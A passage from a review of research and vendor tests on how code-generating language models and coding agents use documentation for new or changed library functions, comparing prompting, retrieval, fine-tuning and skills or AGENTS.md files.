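The examples had an advantage because GPT-5-mini had seen them when it wrote the tasks. Liu, Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new examples. On the tasks included in this test, the pass rate with examples alone fell from 67.8 to 61.0 percent, still well above the 44.5 percent for signatures. For changed functions, though, the pass rate was 8 points lower with the new examples than with signatures.

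These results conflict with the fairer test by Chen and colleagues, in which documentation without its example did better than the example alone. Chen and colleagues accepted any code with the right output, whereas here the model must call a particular function. Examples made this call more likely, with 88 percent of programs containing it compared with 73 percent for signatures. Among the programs that contained the call, 76 percent passed with examples and 59 percent with signatures, so the difference in scoring explains only part of the conflict. The number of examples may also matter, since the prompts here held up to three and those of Chen and colleagues only one.

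### What retrieval loses

With all the information, retrieval lowered the pass rate from 71.4 to 51.0 percent. The program searched the documentation of every library in the same field and put the five best-matching passages into the prompt. At least one of the five was about the right function in 77.4 percent of tasks.

| Result of the search | Tasks | Passed with retrieved passages | Passed with direct information |
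|---|---|---|---|
| Right function found | 1,292 | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Right function missed | 378 | 1.9% | 60.1% |

Functions the search missed accounted for about 220 of the lost solutions, and weaker results on functions it found accounted for about 121, roughly a third of the loss. On a set of 960 tasks where the search found the right function with each of four kinds of information, the loss with all the information was 6.4 points.

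Liu, Peng and colleagues suggest that the prompt may contain only part of the function's documentation, or that passages about other functions distract the model. They did not distinguish between these explanations. The embedding model probably contributed to the misses because it read only the beginning of long passages. This affected 81 percent of passages when they contained all the information.

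### Training on other functions

Liu, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,502 tasks about 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks about 178 other functions. Ordinary fine-tuning used tasks and solutions without documentation. RAFT added documentation to the training prompts, always for two irrelevant functions and usually for the right one as well. Both methods used LoRA. The team also tried GRACE, MEMIT and a LoRA version of AlphaEdit, an editing method that confines weight changes to directions that have little effect on how the model handles ordinary text.

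| Method | Without documentation | With documentation | Change with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% | |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% | +11.5 points |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% | +14.1 points |
| GRACE | 0.3% | 70.1% | −1.1 points |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% | +0.9 points |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA | 1.1% | 75.6% | +4.3 points |

The tested functions were absent from the training data, so the model could not have memorized them. Its low scores without documentation therefore do not show that training fails to store facts. The same applies to the editing methods, which stored solutions for other functions. With documentation, none of the three editing methods made a statistically significant difference.

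Fine-tuning and RAFT improved the model's use of documentation for functions it had not trained on. With documentation, the untrained model failed 100 tasks. The fine-tuned model solved 57 of these and the RAFT model 69, but they failed 17 and 20 tasks, respectively, that the untrained model had solved. Some of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark, which fails a model for writing its own version of the function even if the code works. The untrained model did this in 24 of the 348 tasks, and each trained model did it only once. But of the 37 failures caused by errors in the surrounding code, the fine-tuned model corrected 16 and the RAFT model 24, which suggests that they also learned a more useful skill.

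### Training on the tested functions

Another experiment, in an appendix, tests memorization. Liu, Peng and colleagues took 296 functions that each had an easy, a medium and a hard task. They trained the model on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, rotating which one they left out. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the same number of tasks about other functions from the same libraries.

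With the original training settings, the model solved 1.9 percent of the new tasks without documentation, hardly more than the control's 1.5 percent. After ten passes over the data at five times the learning rate, it solved 19.5 percent, while the control solved only 1.9 percent. The model therefore learned something about the functions themselves. But it solved 97.4 percent of its training tasks, so most of what it learned did not carry over to new ones. The untrained model solved 65.6 percent of the same test tasks with documentation.

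Two solved tasks per function is very little training material. In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues got poor results with five examples per function and clearly better results with ten. The 19.5 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how training performs with few examples than of how well it can perform.

With documentation in the prompt, earlier training on the tested functions made little difference. The model trained on them solved 74.6 percent of the tasks and the control solved 73.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

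### An early result in favor of training

Training did better than documentation in the earliest of these comparisons, *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), whose benchmark Wu, Yao and colleagues later used to test *ReCode*. Liu, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to Python functions, such as a new `reverse` argument for numpy.argsort, and write 670 problems that the changes help to solve. For each change, they trained a fresh copy of a model with LoRA, either on the docstring (the function's description in its source code) or on a mix of two solved problems about that change and two about an unrelated one.

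The main measure counts a solution only if it passes with the changed function and fails with the old one, which shows that the solution depends on the change. The table gives results for DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, which has seven billion weights. The last column covers a sample of HumanEval problems.

| Method | Solved using the change | Solved in any way | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 46.8% | 67.1% |
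| Docstring in the prompt | 11.8% | 50.9% | |
| Training on the docstring | 3.6% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Training on solved problems | 29.4% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

Training on solved problems beat putting the documentation in the prompt on the main measure for all three open models. This model learned to use the change, but it solved a smaller share of problems, with or without the change, and its HumanEval score fell by nearly half. An older version of DeepSeek-Coder had no such loss, and Liu, Pandit and colleagues could not explain the difference.

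The comparison also changes both the method and the information supplied, since the trained model had seen solved problems but the prompt contained only a docstring. Examples were the most useful prompt content in NovelAPIBench, so adding solved problems to the prompt might have closed much of the gap. The strength of the model also matters. With the same docstring in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2.9 to 58.7 percent, twice the best result from training a small model.

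Some of the gain from training did not require information about the change being tested. On a subset of problems, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5's score rose from 2.6 to 9.6 percent after training only on unrelated changes. Presumably the model learned what the invented changes tended to look like and guessed some of them.

### Training on thousands of examples

A company's private library poses much the same problem as a library released after a model's cutoff, because public training data contains little or no code that uses the private library. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two libraries from 2024 as stand-ins for private ones: ndonnx, for building machine-learning models from array operations, and numba-cuda, for programming graphics cards in Python. Its 356 tasks are harder than those in NovelAPIBench. The average task needs four to seven of the library's functions,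 depending on the library.

Because little real code was available, each model wrote its own training data from the functions' specifications. It began with problems about a few functions and then combined them into more complex ones. A program discarded solutions that failed automatically written tests or that a language model judged wrong. Zhang and colleagues used the remaining 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda to train the model with LoRA.

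For comparison, they gave the untrained model the exact specifications of all the functions a task needed, without examples. In another test, a program retrieved the four most similar problems and solutions from the training data and put them into the prompt. These are pass rates for one attempt:

| Model and library | No help | Exact specifications | Retrieved examples | Training | Training and specifications |
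|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% | 41.9% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 15.9% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8.1% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Training beat exact specifications in three of these four cases, and in both cases for a third model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The scores without help are well above zero because models could solve some tasks with ordinary Python instead of the library.

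The retrieved examples allow the closest comparison between prompting and training because both methods used the same material. Training scored 5 to 10 points higher, a much smaller lead than in CodeUpdateArena. However, the trained model had learned from thousands of examples, while the prompt held only four.

Differences in how often each function appeared in training probably explain most of the conflict with the memorization test in NovelAPIBench, which used two solved tasks per function. The ndonnx library has 179 functions, and each training example for Qwen used 3.7 of them on average, so the full training set had about 400 uses per function. DeepSeek-Coder kept improving with more data. With five attempts per task, it solved 33.3 percent of the ndonnx tasks before training, 50.6 percent after 1,000 examples and 68.5 percent after 40,000.

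The quality of the training examples also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write examples from the complete documentation, without the gradual combination and the checks, the same amount of training brought Qwen to only 33.0 percent on ndonnx and 17.9 percent on numba-cuda.

Training also damaged general ability less than in CodeUpdateArena, changing HumanEval scores by between −6.1 and +0.4 points. This may be partly because the learning rate was a tenth of the one in CodeUpdateArena, although the training data also differed. Documentation did more harm than training. When a program added passages about the private library to every HumanEval prompt, scores fell by 10 to 32 points. A system that retrieves documentation only when a task needs it, like the one Jain and colleagues built, should avoid most of this loss.

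### Training on raw text

In *KoCo-Bench*, neither training nor retrieval helped a small model write code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KOCO-BENCH*, collected the documentation, source code and usage examples of 11 recent software frameworks. The tasks were to write functions for real projects based on these frameworks and to answer multiple-choice questions about them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had these scores:

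| Method | Functions written correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 6.5% | 29.7% |
| LoRA | 6.5% | 26.7% |
| Retrieval | 7.4% | 30.3% |

The differences in the first column mean little. The score is an average over four fields, and the untrained model leads only because of its score in model optimization. In another field, frameworks for retrieval, every method scored zero. The functions average 52 lines and have to pass several tests, so writing them is probably too difficult for this model with or without help. The questions are more informative, and retrieval and fine-tuning helped about equally on them. As in the editing experiments, a model could recall facts about a library without being able to program with it.

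Results after training were worse with larger collections of material, but collection size made no clear difference to retrieval. Training on a second framework from the same field left the score on the first framework at 7.1 percent, while training on one from a different field reduced it to 3.6 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model alone wrote 6.1 percent of the functions correctly. When it could search the same material and run its code as an agent, it reached 34.2 percent overall and 62.5 percent for the retrieval frameworks. Two open-source agents using a 32-billion-weight Qwen model did slightly worse than that model alone, so access to documentation and tools helped only when the model could use them.

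Other experiments confirm that raw text is poor training material. In CodeUpdateArena, training on docstrings gave no gain. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on the source code of numba-cuda, and the model's pass rate fell from 16.0 to 2.4 percent. Source code shows how a library works inside but contains few programs that use it. A developer who wants to train a model on a new release therefore needs to write solved problems, using the release notes and manual as a starting point.

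### Supplied facts and trained skill

Liu, Peng and colleagues propose using the prompt to supply facts that change, such as signatures and import paths, and training to improve the model's skill at using them. This fits well with their own results, in which training on other functions helped only when documentation was present. It also fits well with *ReCode*, by Wu, Yao and colleagues, in which training on update notes helped a model follow notes about functions it had not trained on.

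The private-library experiments show that a model's weights can also store facts about a library, given enough training. On the ndonnx tasks, the trained models called 62 percent of the functions a task needed, while untrained models with the exact specifications in the prompt called only 47 percent. But 4.3 percent of the trained models' library calls were to functions that did not exist, compared with 1.6 percent for the models with specifications.

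DeepSeek-Coder made an error that illustrates the missing skill when it was asked to multiply an array by a number. The prompt included the information that ndonnx.multiply needs at least one ndonnx array and that ndonnx.asarray creates one. The model called multiply on the raw input without converting it, so the program failed.

Combining training with documentation in the prompt works best when the documentation is right. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding exact specifications to the prompt improved every trained model, but ordinary retrieval often made a trained model slightly worse. Retrieval found only 19 to 23 percent of the necessary functions for ndonnx and 4 to 10 percent for numba-cuda, depending on the method. The models had also trained without documentation in their prompts, which may have made them worse at using it. RAFT avoids that problem by including documentation,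 some of it irrelevant, during training.

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, draw a similar distinction between skills and facts, but their experiments offer little evidence about libraries. They gave Gemma 3, a model with four billion weights, the same examples either in the prompt or as training data, for tasks such as labeling parts of speech and planning deliveries. Training worked much better than prompting for planning. Fine-tuning all the weights on 64 labeling examples also wiped out the model's ability to answer general questions. LoRA preserved that ability with 64 examples but also caused forgetting with 512. Bohnet and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that training is a poor way to add facts, and did not test it themselves.

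Lessons from running code can be stored outside the model's weights. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes a system that runs the code a model writes for a private library and stores lessons from the results, including how individual functions behave and how they work together. The system adds these notes to later prompts alongside the documentation. Unlike trained weights, the notes can be used with a new model unchanged.

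Training data can also be reused when the model is replaced. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, examples written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B worked for Llama 3.1 8B and raised the 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 24.6 to 53.2 percent on ndonnx. Someone would still have to revise the examples whenever the library changed.

A stronger model may need less training of this kind. On 1,476 tasks from NovelAPIBench, Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights solved 71.6, 85.0 and 85.4 percent with documentation and no fine-tuning. Moving from the smallest to the middle model raised the success rate about as much as fine-tuning did. Combining several unfamiliar functions remained difficult even for a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, solved only 39.0 percent of the numba-cuda tasks and 37.9 percent of the ndonnx tasks with exact specifications in its prompt.

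## Vendors' tests of agents that look documentation up

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher or a retrieval program chose the documentation that went into the prompt. A coding agent often has to find the documentation itself, and may never look for it. Most tests of whether agents look for documentation come from vendors, the companies that make a framework, a model or a documentation service. These tests use recent models and realistic tasks, but they are small, and the vendor is often testing its own product.

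### One request, step by step

An agent usually reaches a documentation service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that, as Optimizely defines it, lets agents connect to external tools and data sources. A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server. Suppose a project uses PyTorch 2.2, and a programmer asks the agent for code that fits a straight line to some points:

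1. At the start of the session, the agent's program asks the server for a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a list of arguments, and the program puts all of these into the model's prompt.
2. The model receives the programmer's request along with the tool descriptions. It can write the code immediately or write a call to a tool.
3. A call names the library, the version and the subject, for example `get_docs("pytorch", "2.2", "least squares")`. To fill in the version, the model first has to read the project's requirements file or check the installed package.
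4. The agent's program sends the call to the server, which searches its collection and returns a few passages. The program adds them to the prompt.
5. The model writes code that uses torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B), or makes another call if the passages are not enough.

The model can misread or ignore the passages, as it can when a researcher supplies them. The choice in the second step is new, and the model has to make it from only a short description of the tool. *A/B Testing MCP Servers*, a guide to the testing program pytest-aitest, warns that small changes to a description can have big effects. In the third step, the model may leave out the version and get passages about the newest release.

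### Ways of delivering documentation

Context7, a documentation service from Upstash, covers many libraries by indexing their public documentation. At first it only parsed the documentation files in each project's repository, so it gave poor results for poorly documented projects. Upstash tested it and found that most of the questions it failed could have been answered with access to the source code. A library's maker can also run an MCP server for its own documentation. Sorensen, whose company sells such servers, recommends this in *Best MCP Server for Giving Coding Agents Access to Documentation* for companies whose customers use coding agents. Google's Developer Knowledge API gives agents access to the documentation of Google's own products through MCP.

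A simpler method is llms.txt, a plain-text index that a website's owner puts at a fixed address for language models to read. An agent can use the index to find the pages it needs, but few agents seem to fetch it without being told to. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found that 28 percent of about 137,000 domains published the file, and that 97 percent of those files received no requests in May 2026. The domains were not limited to software documentation, where the file is probably more useful, and Southern notes that coding agents were among the file's main readers. But Redocly's *llms.txt is still overhyped* reports that none of the models the company tested read the file unprompted, and that pasting the index into a chat gave worse results than pasting the documentation itself.

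Skills and instruction files give the agent text stored on the programmer's own computer. The agent's prompt contains only a short description of a skill until the agent loads it. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, according to The Decoder, which also reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use an AGENTS.md instruction file.

Developers can also ship the documentation inside the library. Next.js (2026), a framework for building websites, has included its full documentation in the installed package since version 16.2, released in March 2026. Updating the framework also updates the documentation, so the agent has the right version without a network request, but it still has to open the right file.

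| Method | In the prompt from the start | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation service | Descriptions of the tools | Call a tool and name the library and version |
| llms.txt | Nothing, unless someone adds the address | Fetch the index, then the page |
| Skill | A short description | Load the skill and open any pages it refers to |
| Instruction file | The whole file | Open any pages it refers to |
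| Documentation in the package | Nothing, unless an instruction file mentions it | Find and open the right file |

### Vercel's test with Next.js 16

Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, compared a skill with an instruction file in January 2026. Next.js 16 had introduced functions, such as `forbidden()` and `cacheLife()`, that were not in the training data of the models at the time. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes four configurations. The agent had no documentation in the first and a skill containing the Next.js documentation in the second. The third added an instruction to use the skill, and the fourth replaced the skill with an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md.

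The index listed the names of the files in each directory but contained no documentation text. The agent could use it to find a page about routing, for example, and open it. The instruction to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning" appeared above the list. The index took up 8 kilobytes and did as well as an earlier 40-kilobyte version.

The table shows the share of tasks in which the project compiled (build), passed an automatic check for common mistakes (lint) and passed its tests, followed by the overall pass rate.

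| Configuration | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill and instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel says the skill didn't help because the agent never loaded it in 56 percent of cases. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent loaded the skill in the other 44 percent and still passed no more tasks overall than without it. Perhaps it mostly loaded the skill for tasks it could already do.

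With the instruction, the agent loaded the skill in more than 95 percent of cases, but the results depended on the wording. When the instruction was only that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and then gave the project too little attention. In a task on the new caching feature, it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. When the instruction was to explore the project before invoking the skill, it made both changes.

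### How much the Vercel result can show

Vercel's article does not give the number of tasks, but all the percentages in the table fit a suite of 19. The overall pass rates would then correspond to 10, 10, 15 and 19 tasks passed. Nineteen is the smallest number that fits, but some larger ones, such as 38, also do. The public test repository doesn't settle the question. Vercel's January 2026 description of it, *Next.js Evals*, covers more than 50 tasks for Next.js 15 and does not identify the set for version 16.

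No whole number of tasks out of 19 gives 56 percent. The figure may include repeated runs, since Vercel retried tasks to reduce the effect of chance, and 32 of 57 runs (three per task) is 56 percent. Or it may come from an earlier, less reliable version of the suite, because Vercel reports it before describing how it improved the tasks.

If there were 19 tasks and they were a random sample of possible Next.js tasks, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be wide:

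| Configuration | Tasks passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation, or skill alone | 10 of 19 | 32–73% |
| Skill and instruction to use it | 15 of 19 | 57–91% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 19 of 19 | 83–100% |

Comparing results on the same tasks across configurations is more informative. The agent with the index passed every task, including nine that the agent without documentation failed. If the index made no difference, each of these nine tasks would be equally likely to favor either configuration, and the probability that all nine would favor the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256. Between the index and the skill with instructions, the results differed on only four tasks, and the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8.

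The test is therefore good evidence that access to documentation helped with functions the model had not learned, but weak evidence that an instruction file works better than a skill the agent has been told to use. Vercel takes the agent's score on the tests, five points lower with the skill than with no documentation, as a sign that an unused skill may distract the agent, but that difference amounts to a single task.

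Vercel attributes the index's success to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. A commenter on Hacker News objected that a skill's description is also in the prompt. The agent had to decide whether to read the documentation with either the index or the skill, since the index contained only file names. The two configurations differed in how much information the prompt contained about the available pages and how direct its instruction to read them was.

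### When an agent doesn't know that it should look

In late January 2026, developers of Next.js tested whether an agent consults documentation when it already remembers an older way to do the task. Their request was "Log every request to the console". In earlier versions, a programmer would do this in a file called `middleware.ts`, but in version 16 the file is `proxy.ts`. The request mentions neither, so nothing in it suggests that the framework has changed. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, the record of the resulting change, gives the pass rates for three instructions:

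| Instruction | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning" | 0% |
| "CRITICAL: MUST read docs" | about 20–40% |
| "What you remember is WRONG" | 100% (6 of 6) |

The first instruction is the one from the test in which the index had a perfect score. Its failure here suggests that the perfect score depended on tasks that gave the agent some reason to open the documentation. The last result may not hold up either, because it comes from six runs of one task, and the developers chose the wording with that task in mind.

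They say the word "WRONG" lowers the model's confidence, but the test gives no evidence about why the wording works. The Hacker News discussion includes an even smaller test with Google's coding program Antigravity. The agent followed the project's AGENTS.md in none of three attempts when an instruction read "Follow the instructions in AGENTS.md", and in all three when it read "I will follow the instructions in AGENTS.md". Phrases that work for one model may well fail for another.

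A stronger instruction can make an agent read documentation before every task, even for functions it already knows. This adds tokens and can lead the model away from a correct call, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. An agent could compile a draft first and read the documentation only if that failed, but code that uses an old convention may compile without errors or warnings.

The developers of Next.js chose to have the agent always read the documentation. In version 16.3, Next.js adds a block to AGENTS.md when a programmer starts the development server and the server detects a coding agent. The block begins with "This is NOT the Next.js you know", followed by an instruction to read the relevant guide in the installed package before writing any code. Programmers can turn this off. The index in Vercel's test listed the documentation files, but this block gives only their location,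 so the test's perfect score does not directly apply to it.

In the same release, the developers retired the skills that had taught agents about the framework, along with the documentation tools in the Next.js MCP server. They kept MCP for information that documentation cannot contain, such as the errors in the program the agent is working on. They also introduced skills for longer jobs, such as converting a whole project to a new caching system. According to their current guide for coding agents, from October 2026, Next.js supplies knowledge of the framework through the bundled documentation, and skills are for workflows.

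### Google's test of a skill

Google's developers got a much better result from a skill. Language models often write code for outdated versions of Google's SDKs (software development kits), the libraries programs use to call its Gemini models. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill that lists the current models and SDKs, gives short code samples and links to the full documentation. The developers tested it on 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code. With the skill enabled, the model had one tool to load the skill and another to fetch web pages.

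Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33 of the 117 prompts (28.2 percent) without the skill and 113 (96.6 percent) with it. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each passed 6.8 percent without the skill and also did very well with it. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved far less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

A prompt counted as a failure if the code used an old SDK, so a program with the right SDK could pass despite a serious mistake. The skill names the right SDK, so the model mostly had to copy a fact from its prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they gave models the exact library versions to use. The Gemini result shows that a skill can correct the choice of SDK almost completely, but it does not show how many of the programs worked.

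This result also contrasts with Vercel's finding that the agent usually left the skill unopened. Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably loaded the skill in most of the tests, since it passed 80 more prompts. The test conditions made this easy, because the model had only two tools, its system instruction came from Google's own coding agent, and the skill covered the exact subject of every prompt. An agent in an ordinary project may have many skills and tools, and the request may not mention the library at all.

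Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update the skill by hand, so an old copy could eventually do more harm than good. Documentation inside the package avoids this problem because it arrives with each new version.

### Context7 tested by its maker and by a user

Upstash's benchmark of its own product, *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge*, shows a large benefit, but its design favors the product. The 50 questions covered libraries that had changed or appeared after the model's training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them once with Context7 and once without any documentation or web search. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the code and compared it with current documentation, and a person reviewed the verdicts.

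| Result | Without documentation | With Context7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code did not run | 13 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Did not follow current documentation | 50 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Invented functions or options | 10 | 0 |
| Refused to answer | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Upstash states that it selected questions the model was likely to get wrong, and that it expected all 50 answers without documentation to fail. The results therefore don't measure how often Context7 helps in everyday work. The count of one program that did not run is also generous, because two others, for the libraries Encore and Convex, ran only after someone fixed errors in their project setup.

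The prompts told the model either to answer from its own knowledge or to use Context7, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent would call the service without being told to. Some questions also indicated that something had changed. One in Upstash's *Appendix* asks for a script that searches the web through OpenAI's service and specifies "the current tool type, not the legacy one". With Context7, the model's script used the current tool but still requested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

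In another case, the model wrote that Context7 had returned the correct documentation, then used the old pattern anyway. Ashik and colleagues saw the same behavior in much weaker models. Such failures seem to have been rare here, since only eight answers departed from the documentation, most of them in small details.

A test by a user of the service had the opposite result. In October 2025, ZK (2025), which makes a web application framework, asked Claude Code ten common questions about the framework. The answers scored 73.8 percent without Context7 and 59 percent with it. If each question counted equally, the difference is about one and a half questions and could be due to chance.

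The choice of questions may also explain part of the conflict with Upstash's result. A model is most likely to answer common questions well from memory, so a poorly chosen passage can only harm those answers. Upstash asked mostly about things the model could not know. Supermodel, another vendor of tools for coding agents, reports that a server can make agents' work worse even when every agent uses it and no calls fail. Counting calls to a documentation service therefore cannot replace comparing the finished code.

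### Errors in skills and documentation

A skill restates information from the documentation, so it can contain its own mistakes. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* (May 2026) compared skills with documentation for its website-building service. Agents attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with the existing documentation, with pages that Wix's writers had improved after studying the agents' failures, and with skills, for some tasks through an MCP server.

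The improved pages raised the completion rate from 67 to 87 percent on tasks that involved extending a Wix site. In a direct comparison on the same kind of task, agents completed 85 percent with the improved pages and 78 percent with skills. On tasks that used Wix's web API, both methods reached 80 percent.

These rates are less reliable than Vercel's because the agents judged their own work. The writers also seem to have corrected the pages using failures on the same tasks, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new tasks. The individual failures are more informative. One skill's sample code lacked an export declaration, and the agent tried several variants before the program compiled. Another skill recommended a different library from the one the project was set up to use, so the agent had to build a component twice. Where the skills were accurate, agents worked faster with them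 than with the documentation.

The Wix study also found that agents took longer with MCP than with the documentation website, although they read less text in total. The website had all the information about a function on one page, which an agent could fetch in one step, but the MCP server divided it among several tools, so the agent needed more calls.

Documentation can also mislead an agent. Around September 2026, the developers of Next.js asked an agent to convert a page to the framework's new caching system. The test required the agent to keep a function that tells the framework which pages to prepare in advance. The agent kept the function when it had no documentation, but when it had the bundled documentation, it read the migration guide, wrongly concluded that the function was unnecessary, and deleted it. The developers then rewrote the guide to state what happens if the function is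 missing. The agent passed one of two attempts with the old guide and both attempts with the new one. This is consistent with an improvement, but two attempts with each guide are far too few to establish one.

Microsoft (2026) tests documentation changes before publishing them by using a program that intercepts the agent's request for a page and returns an edited copy. In work on the SharePoint Framework, Microsoft's developers used this method to try out a warning on a page about a new release and found that adding only a tip did not work. Agents can apparently overlook information on a page they have read, as people do.

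### Skills for longer jobs

Skills do better when the agent needs a procedure as well as facts. In Next.js' *test* of two migrations, also from about September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 converted a project to a new feature once without help, once with the bundled documentation and once with a skill for that migration. A smaller model checked each result against a list of requirements.

| Migration | No help | Bundled documentation | Skill |
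|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Prefetching | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cache Components | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

In the first migration, only the agent with the skill wrote tests for the old behavior, made the change and then reran the tests. The agent that read the documentation did not do this, although the documentation explained the feature.

The scores in the second row are less certain. The checking model first gave the agent without help 7 of 7, and the developers lowered that score to 5 after reading the record of the agent's work. They did not audit the other two scores the same way, so the differences in that row may come from grading errors.

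Tessl's ratings of Vercel's skills, on its *next-skills* page, show a similar pattern. Agents scored 1.25 times as high with the skill for upgrading Next.js as without it, but only 1.09 times as high with the skill that contains general knowledge of the framework. Each rating is based on three tasks.

### Results with newer models

Since Vercel's first test, the Next.js developers have published results for many more models. A run from March 17, 2026, in Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks. These are some of them:

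| Model | Without documentation | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 52% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

Every model did better with the documentation, but the scoring exaggerates the benefit. The last column counts a task as passed if the agent passed it either with or without documentation, so a task that the agent could do from memory but failed after reading the documentation would not lower the score. The agent also gets a second try at every task it failed, and some of those tries would have succeeded without any help. Even so, a second try alone is unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all seven tasks it had failed.

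The documentation helped some models much more than others with similar starting scores. GPT-5.2 Codex and MiniMax M2.7 each passed 11 tasks without it. With it, GPT-5.2 Codex passed seven more, while MiniMax M2.7 passed only two more. Like the older Gemini models in Google's test, MiniMax M2.7 had access to the right page but made poor use of it.

The newest models leave less room for improvement. In December 2026, *AI Agent Evaluations* from Nuxt, another web framework, listed success rates of 100 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, and 97 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages fit a suite of 32 tasks, in which 97 percent would mean one failure. On the first try, the two Claude models each failed one task and GPT-6.2 Astra failed five.

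The Nuxt results do not separate agents with documentation from agents without it, so they cannot show whether these models still need it. They may also be a poor measure of how agents handle recent changes, because Nuxt's developers created the test repository in November 2025, and models with a cutoff in mid-2026 have probably seen many of the functions involved. Such a suite stays useful for measuring the effect of documentation only if its makers keep adding tasks for releases that the models have not yet learned.

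## Records of coding agents at work

In the vendors' tests, someone chose the tasks and the documentation the agent could reach. Logs, such as transcripts of programming sessions or a website's record of requests, show which documents agents open. Some logs come from ordinary work, and others from tests in which a researcher recorded everything the agent did.

### Documentation in ordinary sessions

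In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of transcripts that programmers contributed from their work with coding agents. From 5,850 sessions, they sampled 559 by agent and length so that very short and very long sessions would not dominate, and they oversampled the less common agents. Their program could read 557 of these sessions, which contained 94,813 events, such as opening a file, editing code or running a test.

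An event counted as a documentation interaction if the agent searched for, read or wrote a documentation file in the project. There were 3,033 of them, about 3 percent of all events. The share of sessions with at least one varied between agents:

| Agent | Sessions with documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Claude Code | 238 of 380 | 63% |
| OpenCode | 45 of 99 | 45% |
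| Codex | 16 of 43 | 37% |
| Cursor | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Pooling these rates would be misleading, because the result depends on how many sessions Gao and Chen took from each agent. Claude Code accounts for 68 percent of the sample but 84 percent of the whole collection. Over the full sample, 56.7 percent of sessions touched documentation. Weighting the agents by their shares of the collection raises this to 59.8 percent but doesn't correct for the sampling by length.

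The table also doesn't show that Claude Code reads more documentation than Codex. One agent, which Gao and Chen do not name, handles nearly all files through shell commands, so the file names appear only in the text of those commands. An early version of their program overlooked these names and found no documentation events for that agent, and the final version may still miss some events.

Most of this documentation had little to do with libraries. Instruction files accounted for 35.4 percent of the interactions, and the agents' own plans and notes for 25.1 percent. API references accounted for 1.3 percent, or 40 events, and the agents made only 16 calls to documentation tools. But the method misses web pages, explanations inside source code, and instruction files that load automatically, so the agents probably looked up libraries more often than it recorded.

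Cipollone and colleagues argued that an agent consults documentation only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. When agents in these sessions searched for or read documentation, a failure had prompted them only 9.7 percent of the time. The agent's first response to 2,034 failed tests, builds and tool calls was to read documentation in only 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for reading code and 20 percent for simply trying again. This doesn't refute the argument, because an agent can notice a gap without an error. But agents evidently won't reliably consult documentation after an error from an outdated call.

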